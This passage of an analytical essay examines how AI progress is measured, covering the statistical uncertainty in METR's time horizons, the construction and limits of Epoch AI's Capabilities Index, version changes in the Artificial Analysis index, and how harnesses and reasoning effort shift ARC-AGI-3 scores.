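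Both errors made the trend slightly too steep. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, whereas GPT-4, at 4 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.6, at 12 hours, are about seven and a half doublings apart.

### Why the newest point is the least certain

After the correction, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6 at 11 hours 59 minutes. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives the interval as 5 to 66 hours. The top of that range is more than twice the length of the longest task in the set, so it comes from extending the curve beyond METR's data.

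METR needs both tasks that a model passes and tasks that it fails to set lower and upper limits on the model's horizon. Opus 4.6 passed some of the hardest tasks in the set, which left few failures to constrain the far end of the curve, so small changes elsewhere could shift it substantially. Lee quotes METR's David Rein as writing, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

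Failures on very short tasks can raise a model's estimated 50% horizon. When a METR researcher changed Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every attempt at tasks under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better. A steep logistic curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, so occasional failures on them flatten the fitted curve, which then reaches 50% at a longer task length. Removing those failures made the curve steeper, which also almost doubled the 80% horizon to more than 2 hours.

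METR tried many such changes in its March 2026 modelling note. The table gives the Opus 4.6 results for some of them. The figure for a shared slope was calculated backward from a noise-adjusted value in the note.

| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| METR's standard curve, all tasks | 11 h 59 min |
| Failures on tasks under 15 minutes changed to passes | about 9 h |
| One slope (β) shared by all models | about 8 h 20 min |
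| Standard curve, adjusted for noise in task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
| Standard curve, private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for noise | 5 h 20 min |

All of these are below the published value but within the interval of 5 to 66 hours. According to the note, most reasonable alternatives lower the 50% horizons of recent models, and many raise the 80% horizons. The true figure for Opus 4.6 is therefore probably under 12 hours, even though the interval extends much further above the published value than below it.

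A single slope shared by all models is the strongest candidate to replace METR's standard curve. The researcher compared methods by leaving out one family of tasks at a time, fitting each curve to the rest and checking how well it predicted the family left out. The shared slope predicted best. Giving every model its own slope seems to add more noise than information. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, a reanalysis of METR's public data from October 2026, also uses a shared slope when it reproduces the chart.

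A few tasks can strongly affect a model's horizon, as the result for private tasks shows. About 15% of the set is public, including all five RE-Bench problems. Leaving out the public tasks changes the 50% horizon by 5 to 10% for most models, but it cut Opus 4.6's by 40%. Almost all of that drop came from RE-Bench. On one of its problems, training a small chat model, Opus 4.5 had failed every time and Opus 4.6 succeeded every time. Memorisation could explain such a jump, so METR asked Anthropic, which replied that it had not trained on any of the public tasks. METR's own simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. Opus 4.6 also does well on other problems that, like those in RE-Bench, consist of making a program faster or better, and METR considers the scores legitimate.

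Errors in task length are harder to deal with. METR compared baseliners who had done the same task and found that 80% of individual times were within a factor of about three of the task's "true" length. For researchers' estimates, the factor was about four. With errors this large, the longest recorded lengths tend to be too high, because a task is more likely to rank among the longest if its recorded length is above its true length. A model that passes those tasks is then credited with completing longer tasks than it actually did.

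METR estimated the size of the effect with a method called SIMEX, which adds more noise to the data in steps, measures how the horizon changes, and extrapolates back to zero noise. With METR's standard curve, the method lowered the horizon of Opus 4.6 by 36% on all tasks and by 26% on the private tasks alone. With one slope shared by all models, the reductions were 6% and 3%. The researcher warns against relying on these numbers and could not rule out any reduction from 0 to 60%. A cruder check, which treats every task longer than 8 hours as 8 hours long, lowered recent models' horizons by 10 to 15%.

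The noise adjustment made no substantial difference to the 50% horizon for models before Opus 4.5. It lowers only the recent end of the chart, which reduces any apparent acceleration. Lee points out that Opus 4.6 scored twice as high as GPT-5.2, released just two months earlier, and that nobody could tell whether such a jump was real or a statistical artefact. Lowering the horizon from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes removes about two thirds of a doubling. At four months per doubling, that is less than three months of progress, but it is enough to matter to a claim that progress sped up over the winter.

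### Whom METR timed, and on what

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin criticizes the chart's inputs rather than its curve. He accuses METR of testing models on contrived tasks and of relying on an "exceedingly small, biased sample of their peers" to measure how long the tasks take humans. He credits METR with being open about the tasks but says it has been less open about the sample. Witkin thinks the chart provides no evidence about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of knowledge workers.

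METR partly accepts the criticism of its sample. Its baseliners were skilled professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, but it acknowledges that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would have been faster. Other choices made its time horizons shorter. METR ignored failed attempts when it calculated task lengths, because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task. If it had counted someone who gave up after six hours as evidence that the task takes more than six, both the task lengths and the horizons would have been longer. Using the ordinary average would also have lengthened them, by about 25%.

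Witkin's objection to the sample is stronger against the horizon lengths than against their doubling time. If a specialist would need a tenth of the baseliners' time on every task, a 12-hour horizon would be 72 minutes in specialist time, and it would not support the claim that AI can do a day and a half of expert work. The doubling time would change only if the specialists' advantage grew or shrank with the length of the task. This is possible, since knowing a field may save more time on a long project than on a short one.

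Human time is also an imperfect measure of how hard a task is for a model. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* treats METR's method as a form of item response theory, a statistical technique that places test-takers' ability and questions' difficulty on one scale. The technique usually estimates a question's difficulty from how test-takers do on it, but METR in effect ties difficulty to human time, so the result can be read in hours. The paper finds that human time tracks difficulty for AI well over the whole range, but with a notable kink between 2 and 30 minutes.

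Witkin's complaint about realism draws on a list by Kwa and colleagues of ways in which their tasks differ from real work:

- A program marks every answer, which leaves little room for open-ended work or value judgements.
- No task involves other agents to cooperate or compete with.
- Few tasks require careful use of a limited resource.
- Few tasks punish a single mistake heavily.

METR's note on limits adds that the tasks are mostly well defined and need little background knowledge of a particular codebase. METR considers this hard to fix because developers use reinforcement learning to train models on problems that a computer can mark, rewarding successful attempts. Any task that METR can mark automatically is therefore also the kind that models have practised most. To avoid overstating models' ability, METR would have to build more realistic training environments than the AI companies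 do.

Figures from inside AI companies now give some idea of the size of the gap. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) tracks how often agents complete the company's own research tasks without help. Between March and October, estimated success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Success rates also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

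Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from such data that the benchmark chart badly misrepresents real work. He puts the 80% horizon at about 16 minutes on OpenAI's tasks, after adjusting for ambiguous or impossible ones, and at about nine minutes on Google's. Estimates that extend METR's chart to current models are 33 and 41 times as high. He also finds that the 80% horizon at OpenAI grew far more slowly from June to October than those estimates imply. Part of the gap may come from measuring task length by different people's working time. Naam cites estimates that a specialist can be up to ten times as fast as the generally skilled programmers behind METR's task lengths, but even a tenfold difference would leave a factor of three or four unexplained.

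METR's formula gives a rough check on Naam's claim about growth. I fitted a logistic curve for each month to OpenAI's two groups of tasks, using their geometric midpoints of 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the task lengths. The 50% horizon is about 50 minutes in March and 2 hours 13 minutes in October, a doubling time of five months. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. Each curve rests on two points, and the 80% values lie well outside the range of the data, so the results are only illustrative. They are consistent with Naam's view that high reliability on real tasks has improved slowly. They also suggest that at a 50% success rate, the measure on METR's main chart, performance on real work has been improving at close to the benchmark's pace from a much lower starting point.

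### The update of November 2026

METR's next major revision, by Kinniment and colleagues, focuses on public models and abilities that matter for AI research and development. It includes time horizons and an index called MCI. The appendices cover METR's estimates of task difficulty, diagnostics for the time horizons, and the modelling behind the index.

According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, METR added more open-ended tasks and much longer ones. Longer tasks are the obvious remedy for a chart without an upper bound, but they make the human completion times less reliable. METR has described timing people as very expensive, and it already relied on estimates for most of the longest tasks in the January set. The lengths of the new tasks are also estimates. If they are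 no more accurate than METR's earlier ones, about one in five will be wrong by more than a factor of four.

The doubling time of roughly 3.6 months that Faisal took from The Information is still only a press figure. Newsroom America gives four months for the earlier version of the chart, but that figure fits only recent models. For the whole period since 2019, Kwa and colleagues found seven months. The drop from 4 months to 3.6 is too small to count as evidence of faster growth, since choosing a different curve can change the latest horizons by a third. Both figures support the view that horizons on tasks that a computer can grade were still growing exponentially in late 2026.

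Progress looked different on tasks that call for judgement. In one exercise, models designed new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers then graded. Newsroom America reports that the staff considered none of them useful. It also reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached a level that METR calls "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". Both results can be true if the bar is lower than what METR's staff would want to use. In that case, models improved over the year but did not become useful for this job. In another exercise, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

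These exercises partly answer Witkin's objection, because they don't require answers that a program can mark. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who is joining the University of California, Berkeley, welcomed the move to more creative evaluations and said that much more work was needed. The exercises do not yet give a rate of progress, because a grade such as "borderline above the bar" has no unit from which to calculate a doubling time. Comparing models over time also requires expert graders to apply the same standard to each new model. Matt Putz, one of the update's contributors, expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish.

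## Indices that put many benchmarks on one scale

Epoch AI puts the useful life of a benchmark at one to three years, which is too short to show a long trend. For example, none of three mathematics tests in its data can measure the whole gap between LLaMA-7B and GPT-5. In early 2023, Meta's LLaMA-7B scored 11% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and GPT-4 scored 92%. GSM8K separated those two models well but could barely distinguish GPT-4 from anything better. OTIS Mock AIME, modelled on an American school competition, covers a higher range. GPT-4 scored 1% on it and GPT-5 scored 87%. On the first three tiers of FrontierMath, which is harder still, GPT-5 scored 25%.

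An index can cover the full range of model capability by linking benchmarks through the models tested on more than one of them. The method is item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who had sat different exams, as Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has no external measure of difficulty like METR's human working times, so Epoch AI infers each benchmark's difficulty from the models' scores.

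### The formula and its scale

The ECI assumes that a model's score on a benchmark, as a fraction between 0 and 1, follows

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

- C is the model's capability, the number that Epoch AI publishes as its ECI.
- D is the benchmark's difficulty, on the same scale as C.
- α is the benchmark's slope, which sets how fast scores rise as capability increases.
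- σ is the logistic function, the S-shaped curve behind METR's time horizons.

When C equals D, the expected score is 50%. Turning the formula round gives a model's capability from a single score:

C = D + (1/α) × ln(score / (1 − score)).

Two benchmarks of equal difficulty can have different slopes. Epoch AI puts both WeirdML and ARC-AGI at a difficulty of 145.4, with slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model needs about 35 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but about 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI is therefore better at separating models near that difficulty, while WeirdML stays useful for longer.

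Epoch AI estimates every C, D and α together, choosing the values that best reproduce the observed scores. Its Bayesian method gives a range of plausible values for each model, and Epoch AI publishes the average with a 90% interval. The fit does not use release dates, developers or training compute, so the formula doesn't force capability to rise steadily over time.

The formula doesn't determine the scale. Adding 100 to every C and every D leaves all the differences unchanged, and doubling every C and D while halving every α leaves all the predicted scores unchanged. Epoch AI removes this freedom by fixing two models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. If r is a model's capability on the raw scale of the fit, then

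ECI = 130 + 20 × (r − r of Claude 3.5 Sonnet) / (r of GPT-5 − r of Claude 3.5 Sonnet).

The two anchor models have no error margin as a result. The interval for any other model describes its position relative to them.

### How an error travels along the chain

Suppose benchmarks X and Y both have a slope of 0.1, and an older model was tested on both. It scored 88% on X. Since ln(0.88/0.12) is about 2, and 2 divided by 0.1 is 20, the model's capability is 20 points above X's difficulty. It scored 50% on Y, so its capability equals Y's difficulty, and Y must be 20 points harder than X. A newer model was tested only on Y and scored 73%. Since ln(0.73/0.27) is about 1, its capability is 10 points above Y's difficulty and therefore 30 points above X's.

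Now suppose the older model had scored 80% on X, perhaps because the tester used a different harness. Then ln(0.8/0.2) is 1.39, Y is only 14 points harder than X, and the newer model is 24 points above X. That is about 6 points lower than before, or some five months of progress at 15 points a year, although the newer model's own benchmark score hasn't changed. The older model drops by the same amount, so the gap between the two is still 10 points. The error affects comparisons that rely on the link between X and Y, such as one between the newer model and a model that took only X.

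An error in a benchmark score shifts a model's place on the common scale less when the benchmark is steeper. If X had ARC-AGI's slope of 0.21, the same change from 88% to 80% would move the newer model by about 3 points. But a steep benchmark covers a narrow range, so a long chain needs more of them and has more links where errors can enter. Many models at each link average out chance errors, but they do not correct the error if one group of testers used a harness that lowered all their scores on X.

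A model that scores near 0% or 100% on a benchmark is of little use for comparing that benchmark's difficulty with another's. GPT-4 scored 92% on GSM8K and 1% on OTIS Mock AIME, which gives little information about how far apart the two are in difficulty. With a slope of 0.1, the difference between 1% and 2% corresponds to 7 ECI points, but the difference between 50% and 51% corresponds to less than half a point. Epoch AI's error model accounts for this, so a score of 50% determines a model's capability about five times as precisely as a score of 1%. Most of the information linking GSM8K to OTIS Mock AIME therefore has to come from benchmarks of intermediate difficulty.

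### Where the scores come from

Epoch AI combines its own test runs with scores from benchmark creators and AI developers. According to its *FAQ*, the developers reported the scores for a set of older benchmarks, which Epoch AI added to widen the range of difficulty. The early part of the ECI timeline therefore relies on the kind of self-reported data that makes launch tables hard to compare.

Epoch AI acknowledges that developers may report only their best results, but says its own runs and the independent leaderboards dilute this effect because they publish scores whatever the outcome. The formula also offers some protection, because if every developer inflated its scores on a benchmark by the same amount in log-odds, the benchmark's estimated difficulty would fall and the models' capability estimates would stay the same. Uneven inflation would distort those estimates because it would appear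 as a difference in capability.

According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the index currently covers 41 benchmarks. A model qualifies if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90% after benchmarks are adjusted to a common range. All of a qualifying model's scores count, including those near 0% or 100%.

Each benchmark enters the fit as one average score, even if it has thousands of questions. Question-by-question results would be better, but many benchmarks don't publish them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the ECI, points out that splitting a benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty would in effect double its weight, even though the answers would be the same.

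An older version of Epoch AI's table gave separate ECI values for different settings of the same model. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had an ECI of 138.1 without extended reasoning and 142.5 with a reasoning budget of about 32,000 tokens. Aigazine reports that the index now takes each model's strongest result across all settings. The table below compares the older values with those in a later Epoch AI dataset, which has one value per model.

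| Model | Release date | Older ECI, by reasoning effort | Later ECI, one per model (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 12 September 2024 | 135.4 (medium), 136.8 (high) | 136.6 (133.0–138.0) |
| o1 | 17 December 2024 | 140.8 (medium), 140.7 (high) | 142.7 (140.9–143.7) |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 144.1 (medium), 144.3 (high) | 147.1 (145.3–148.5) |

In the older table, the high-effort values show a gain of 7.4 points from o1-mini to o3 in seven months, or 12.6 points a year. The later values show a gain of 10.4 points, or 17.6 a year. The difference can't all be attributed to the new rule, because Epoch AI also collected more data between the two versions, and the interval for o1-mini alone is 5 points wide. Still, the short-run rate for the same three models differs considerably between versions of the index.

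Taking a model's best result on each benchmark gives one point per model, but it can combine results that no single setting achieved. On FrontierMath, o4-mini scored 19% at medium effort and 17% at high effort, so its best score there comes from medium effort, even if high effort gives better scores on other benchmarks. The best of several noisy results also tends to be too high, as with the private variants on Chatbot Arena. If evaluators try more settings on new models than on old ones, the timeline's slope will be slightly too steep.

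### The rate of progress in the original paper

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* was a collaboration between Epoch AI and researchers at Google DeepMind, which funded it. It used 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the 6,802 scores that a complete table would have had.

The paper set its scale by giving WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The capability of record-setting models rose by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), about the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. The paper lists Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 1.81 and GPT-5 at 2.65, which makes one unit equal to roughly 24 ECI points and the yearly rate about 13 ECI points, with an interval of 11 to 16.

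To check whether a few benchmarks were responsible for this rate, the researchers refitted the model 100 times, each time leaving out a random selection of benchmarks. The median rate was 0.54 units a year, and 95% of the results fell between 0.43 and 0.64. This is good evidence that no single benchmark drives the trend. It can't rule out a bias that most of the benchmarks share, because the remaining benchmarks would usually still have it.

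The paper also compares its capability scores with METR's time horizons. A straight line relating capability to the logarithm of the horizon explained 85% of the variation between models. On that line, each doubling of the horizon corresponds to 0.19 units of capability, or about 4.5 ECI points. If capability rose by 0.55 units a year, the horizon would double about every 4 months, although the paper's main text gives "around 5 months".

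The paper's other main use for the index was to detect sudden acceleration. To test this, the researchers simulated a history in which capability grew steadily and then faster, while new benchmarks kept getting harder at the old rate. One set-up had 600 models and 30 benchmarks over a decade, with each model tested on a quarter of the benchmarks. Software then estimated capability from the simulated scores and fitted a line with one bend, whose date it also estimated. It reported an acceleration if the slope after the bend exceeded the slope before it by a set factor.

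The alarm detected a doubled rate quickly, but it also went off falsely in an average of 38% of simulations with no acceleration. That rate ranged from 14% to 54%, depending on the noise and the length of the observation period. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that progress has just doubled in speed. Even if the alarm never missed a real doubling, hearing it should raise that estimate only to about 40%. The researchers therefore recommend using the method alongside other evidence to flag cases for investigation.

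Noise in the scores affected detection speed the most. Raising the noise from half the baseline to four times the baseline made detection take 4.1 times as long on average, while the size of the acceleration had little effect. More careful testing would therefore speed up detection more than a larger acceleration would.

On the real data, the software found the same acceleration in April 2024 as Epoch AI's analysis of the ECI, with the slope rising by a factor of 1.95. The researchers had set the alarm threshold at 2, so the largest change of pace in the data would have narrowly failed to trigger it.

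### What happens when an index changes its tests

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is a weighted average of test results. It doesn't adjust for test difficulty, so adding harder tests tends to lower every model's score. GPT-6 Astra scored 61 on version 4.1.1, according to OpenAI's launch table, and 53 on version 4.3, which Artificial Analysis introduced within a week of the launch.

The revisions also changed the gaps between models. On version 4.1.1, Astra led its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, by only 0.3 points, and Willison quoted Artificial Analysis as saying that Astra "sits beside" it. Astra led Sol by 4 points on version 4.2, which Artificial Analysis (2026) released on 4 September. Five days later, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a 6-point lead on version 4.3. Claude Fable 5.1 led Astra by 4.5 points on version 4.1.1 but tied with it on version 4.3.

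Artificial Analysis had sensible reasons for both changes. Version 4.2 dropped the science test GPQA Diamond, which the best models had saturated, and doubled the weight of tests with private questions or answers to 40% to make the index harder to game. Version 4.3 raised that weight to 45% and replaced Terminal-Bench 2.1 with the harder version 4.0. On the new Terminal-Bench, Astra beat GPT-5.6 Sol by 19.2 percentage points. The test has a weight of 10%, so it accounts for 1.9 of the 6 points between the two models on the index.

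Mixing index versions in one timeline gives misleading results. *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* shows GPT-5.2 in first place on version 4.0, from January 2026, with a score of 51. Plotting that score next to Astra's 53 from September, which is on a different version, would wrongly suggest that AI had gained only two points in eight months. Readers can avoid this mistake by checking the version number.

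The ECI handles new tests better, because a harder benchmark gets a higher D. But Epoch AI fits all the data together, so a model's value may change after an update even if nobody has tested that model again. A timeline should therefore take all its ECI values from the same edition of the table. It should also leave out values from Anthropic's own version, the AECI, which adds so many internal benchmarks that, as the reference page *Epoch AI* notes, the two sets of scores are not directly comparable.

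### Does a point mean anything?

Epoch AI says in its FAQ that the ECI's scale is arbitrary but linear, so in theory going from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as going from 140 to 150. It adds that other things people care about need not rise in proportion to the ECI, but that a change in the slope of the trend indicates faster or slower progress.

*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* disputes that equal differences in ECI scores represent equal differences in capability. The essay compares the ECI to IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 equals the step from 130 to 145 only because test designers defined the scale that way. The ECI's scale is defined by a logistic curve, which treats an improvement from 50% to 73% as equal to one from 73% to 88% on every benchmark. A different curve would give different distances between models. If each benchmark could have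 a curve of its own shape, the scores would establish only the order of the models.

The paper's own checks partly support this. When its researchers replaced the S-curve with a straight line cut off at 0 and 100%, the line predicted held-out scores about equally well, so the data can't show which curve is right. The choice may matter little for the overall picture. According to the essay itself, this part of the problem is relatively minor, as ECI values have a correlation of about 0.97 with the models' simple rank order.

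A larger disagreement, over whether progress is linear or exponential, can come from the choice of scale. If the ECI rises by 15 points a year, a score defined as 2^(ECI/5) ranks the models identically but grows eightfold every year. The actual relationship between the ECI and METR's time horizon is close to this. When Epoch AI launched the index, it found that a 5-point increase went with roughly one doubling of the time horizon.

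The time horizon has a real unit, minutes, but treating those minutes as amounts of capability leads to strange conclusions. If capability were proportional to the horizon, the METR estimates used in the essay, 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 for Claude Opus 4.6, would imply that the step between these two neighbouring releases was larger than all earlier AI progress. The author suggests that the time people need for a task grows exponentially with its difficulty, in which case the logarithm of the horizon would be a closer measure of capability.

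An ECI point has a concrete meaning on any one benchmark. Ten points multiply the odds of success (the ratio of right answers to wrong ones) by e^(10α), where α is the benchmark's slope. That is a factor of 2.2 on WeirdML and 8.2 on ARC-AGI. If all benchmarks had the same slope, a point would mean the same thing on every benchmark, as it does in chess Elo ratings. The essay accepts that such an index could have a proper unit, but it would measure success at answering benchmark questions, and how that relates to general capability would still be unknown.

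The lack of a natural unit matters less for claims about a sudden change of pace. If the index C is rescaled by any smooth, increasing function g, the rate of progress becomes g′(C) × dC/dt. C is the same immediately before and after a sharp bend, so g′(C) cancels out of the ratio of the two slopes. If progress abruptly doubled in speed on the ECI, it also doubled in speed on every such rescaling. But some choice of g could turn a gradual acceleration into a straight line. The argument also fails if the scale itself has a bend, which could happen if the benchmarks changed at the same time as the models.

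### Benchmarks that follow the models

The essay argues that the choice of benchmarks may have made progress look faster in 2024. Benchmark makers design tests to separate the current best models from the next ones, so the tests change as the models do. Reasoning models arrived in 2024, along with many new benchmarks in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, the subjects in which these models are strongest. An index that includes such benchmarks gives more weight to the new models' strengths, so their progress looks faster than it would on a broader set of tests.

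The author's analysis of the ECI data found that benchmarks from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as earlier ones. This fits the explanation, but the author calls the evidence far from conclusive. The ECI gives each benchmark its own slope, which should correct for differences in steepness if the logistic curve is right. The steeper slopes could also have a benign cause, such as better test design.

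Epoch AI sees METR's data as evidence of a real acceleration, since growth in the time horizon sped up by 40% in October 2024, six months after growth in the ECI did. The essay replies that METR's task set may have a similar break where the very short SWAA items give way to the longer HCAST tasks. If success depends more sharply on capability for HCAST than for SWAA, steadily improving models would appear to speed up as they moved from SWAA to HCAST. The average score in METR's data does bend near that point. This objection is stronger against METR than against the ECI, because METR's standard curve has no separate slope for each task.

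Keeping the tests fixed would avoid the problem, and the index built on WeirdML V2 comes closest to doing this. It shows no bend, as the essay's explanation would predict, but it has too little early data to settle whether that explanation is right. A better test would be to run more of the old models on new benchmarks, and the new models on old benchmarks where scores can still rise.

Similar benchmarks also make the index look more precise than it is. Epoch AI's error model treats the scores' deviations from the curve as independent. But three of the five benchmarks Epoch AI ran itself for the original paper were in mathematics, and a model that does unexpectedly well on one of those will probably do so on the others too. The average model in the paper had about seven scores. If their errors had a correlation of 0.3, those seven scores would carry as much information as 2.5 independent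 ones, and the model's interval should be correspondingly wider.

### More than one dimension

The ECI gives each model a single score. This assumes that models good at one kind of test tend to be good at others. Epoch AI checked the assumption by comparing model rankings across 17 benchmarks. The median rank correlation was 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for those in different categories. General ability therefore explains much of the variation between models, but the correlations are low enough to leave plenty of room for specialisation.

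The original paper found that models' strengths vary by developer. On the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its overall capability predicted, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which involves images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. The paper also cites Greg Burnham's analysis, which found that two dimensions account for most of the variation in scores. The first resembles the ECI, and Burnham called the second "Claudiness", a profile of strong coding with weak vision and mathematics.

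A single index value doesn't show how much each skill counts toward it. A model that scores 150 in coding and 140 in mathematics has an index value of 145 if the two are weighted equally. If new coding benchmarks raise the weight of coding to three quarters, the value rises to 147.5, even though the model is no better. At 15 points a year, that gain equals two months of progress. The choice of weights can also determine which models count as record-setters, and so which points appear on a frontier timeline.

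Epoch AI publishes separate scores for software engineering and mathematics. The method, described in *Domain-specific ECI*, keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index and re-estimates only the models' capabilities, using the benchmarks in each subject. This keeps the subject scores on the general scale, so readers can compare a model's mathematics and coding scores. However, any distortion in the general index's difficulties carries over to the subject scores.

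Multidimensional item response theory goes further and estimates the skills themselves. With two skills, the formula becomes

score = σ(α₁C₁ + α₂C₂ − D),

where each model has two capabilities and each benchmark has two slopes, one for each skill. A benchmark can then draw mostly on coding, mostly on vision, or on both, and each skill gets its own timeline. Such a model can also describe patterns that defeat a single scale. People who aren't scientists find ARC-AGI's visual puzzles easy and graduate-level science questions nearly impossible, whereas many AI models show the reverse.

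The extra flexibility requires much more data than evaluators have collected. Many combinations of skills and slopes reproduce the same scores, and when most of the table is empty, repeated fits can produce different sets of skills. Analysts can make the fits agree by adding assumptions, such as that each release in a model family is probably better than the one before. Such assumptions may be reasonable for comparing today's models, but in a timeline meant to measure how fast models improve, they build some of the improvement into the result.

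## The same model tested under different settings

A paired test runs one model in two configurations, so any difference in score, apart from chance, comes from the settings. Comparing that difference with the gain from one model to the next shows how much of the measured progress over time could come from changes in testing. On some current benchmarks, the settings affect scores more than the choice of model does.

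### Two harnesses on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games that come without instructions, so a model must work out the rules and the goal by playing. A model's score depends on how many levels it completes and how many actions it needs compared with first-time human players. The ARC Prize Foundation publishes some of the games but bases its official scores on a "semi-private" set, which it shows only to the models it tests.

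ARC Prize now uses two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and lets it carry forward the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses features the model's developer built to manage long conversations. For GPT-6 Astra, these features preserve the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and summarise the conversation when it grows too long, a process OpenAI calls compaction. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra's best scores are 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter.

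*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which OpenAI published five weeks before Astra's launch, explains why these features matter. GPT-5.6 Sol had done badly on the test under the official harness, which deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. Sol therefore had to work out the game afresh each turn from a list of past moves and brief notes. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. With reasoning retained and compaction switched on, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text.

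Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 held the record before Astra, scoring 30.16% on 24 July 2026, 41 days before Astra's launch, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). The results for Opus 5 do not include the name of the harness, but it was almost certainly the official one, because ARC Prize said that summer that its official scores used a standardised approach without provider-specific settings, and it began reporting Provider Adapter results only with Astra.

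The gain over those 41 days is therefore about 33 points if Astra also uses the Standard harness, and about 70 if it uses the Provider Adapter. Even the 33-point gain compares runs at different levels of reasoning effort, because ARC Prize had time to run Opus 5 only at "high". At that level, Astra scored 54.8% with the Standard harness, about 25 points more than Opus 5. Switching Astra from the Standard harness to the Provider Adapter raised its score by 45 points at the same effort level.

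The 25-point comparison may still be slightly uneven. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* describes a dispute over whether ARC Prize tested OpenAI's models through an older interface that lacked features Anthropic's already had. If it did, Opus 5 had an advantage that a shared harness was supposed to remove, and the real gain was somewhat larger.

The claim in The Decoder's headline has a separate problem, because it compares Sol's 38.3% on the public games with Opus 5's 30.2% on the semi-private ones. ARC Prize's testing policy describes the public games as harder, which would favour Sol's claim. But ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* describes them as easier by design, and the scores fit that description better. With the official harness, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 4.9% on the public games and about 1.5% on the semi-private ones, and Sol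 scored 13.3% and 7.8%. If Sol's 38.3% fell in the same proportion as its score with the official harness, it would be about 22% on the semi-private games, behind Opus 5.

### Reasoning effort and budgets

Reasoning effort controls how much a model thinks before it acts. ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels with each harness.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost of run, Standard (rounded) | Cost of run, Provider Adapter (rounded) |
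|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

In the Standard harness, changing the reasoning effort changes the score by up to 45 points, more than the gain from Opus 5 to Astra. In the Provider Adapter, it changes the score by only about 3 points, partly because scores there are already close to the maximum. A correction for effort measured in one harness therefore can't be applied to another. The harness can also matter more than effort: Astra with no reasoning in the Provider Adapter scores 34 points higher than Astra at maximum effort in the Standard harness.

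Small differences in the table mean little, because ARC Prize runs each configuration only once. Chance may also help explain why "none" beat "low" in the Standard harness.

OpenAI's launch table lists the best score from any effort level, and its 99.9% came from "high". The draft that journalists received before the launch listed 98.6%, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. That figure matches the result at maximum effort. The draft probably explains why Engadget's article gave a different score from OpenAI's post.

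More reasoning effort usually costs more, but Astra's runs with the Standard harness cost almost twice as much with no reasoning as with maximum reasoning. A likely reason is that a model that has not understood a game keeps making moves, and each move adds to the cost.

A spending limit can lower a model's score. ARC Prize's policy caps a single run on the semi-private games at $10,000. All twelve of Astra's runs cost more than that, and the most expensive cost nearly five times as much. Opus 4.8 scored 1.5% at a cost of about $10,000, according to the foundation's announcement. If the cap ended that run early, Astra's larger budget explains part of the gap between the two models. The effect is probably small here, since a model scoring 1.5% was not close to solving the games, but it would matter more for two models with closer scores.

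On the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath Erdős, the number of problems solved is two under a fixed budget and five across all attempts. A timeline that switched from the first count to the second would show a 150% gain without any new model.

### Tools and repeated attempts

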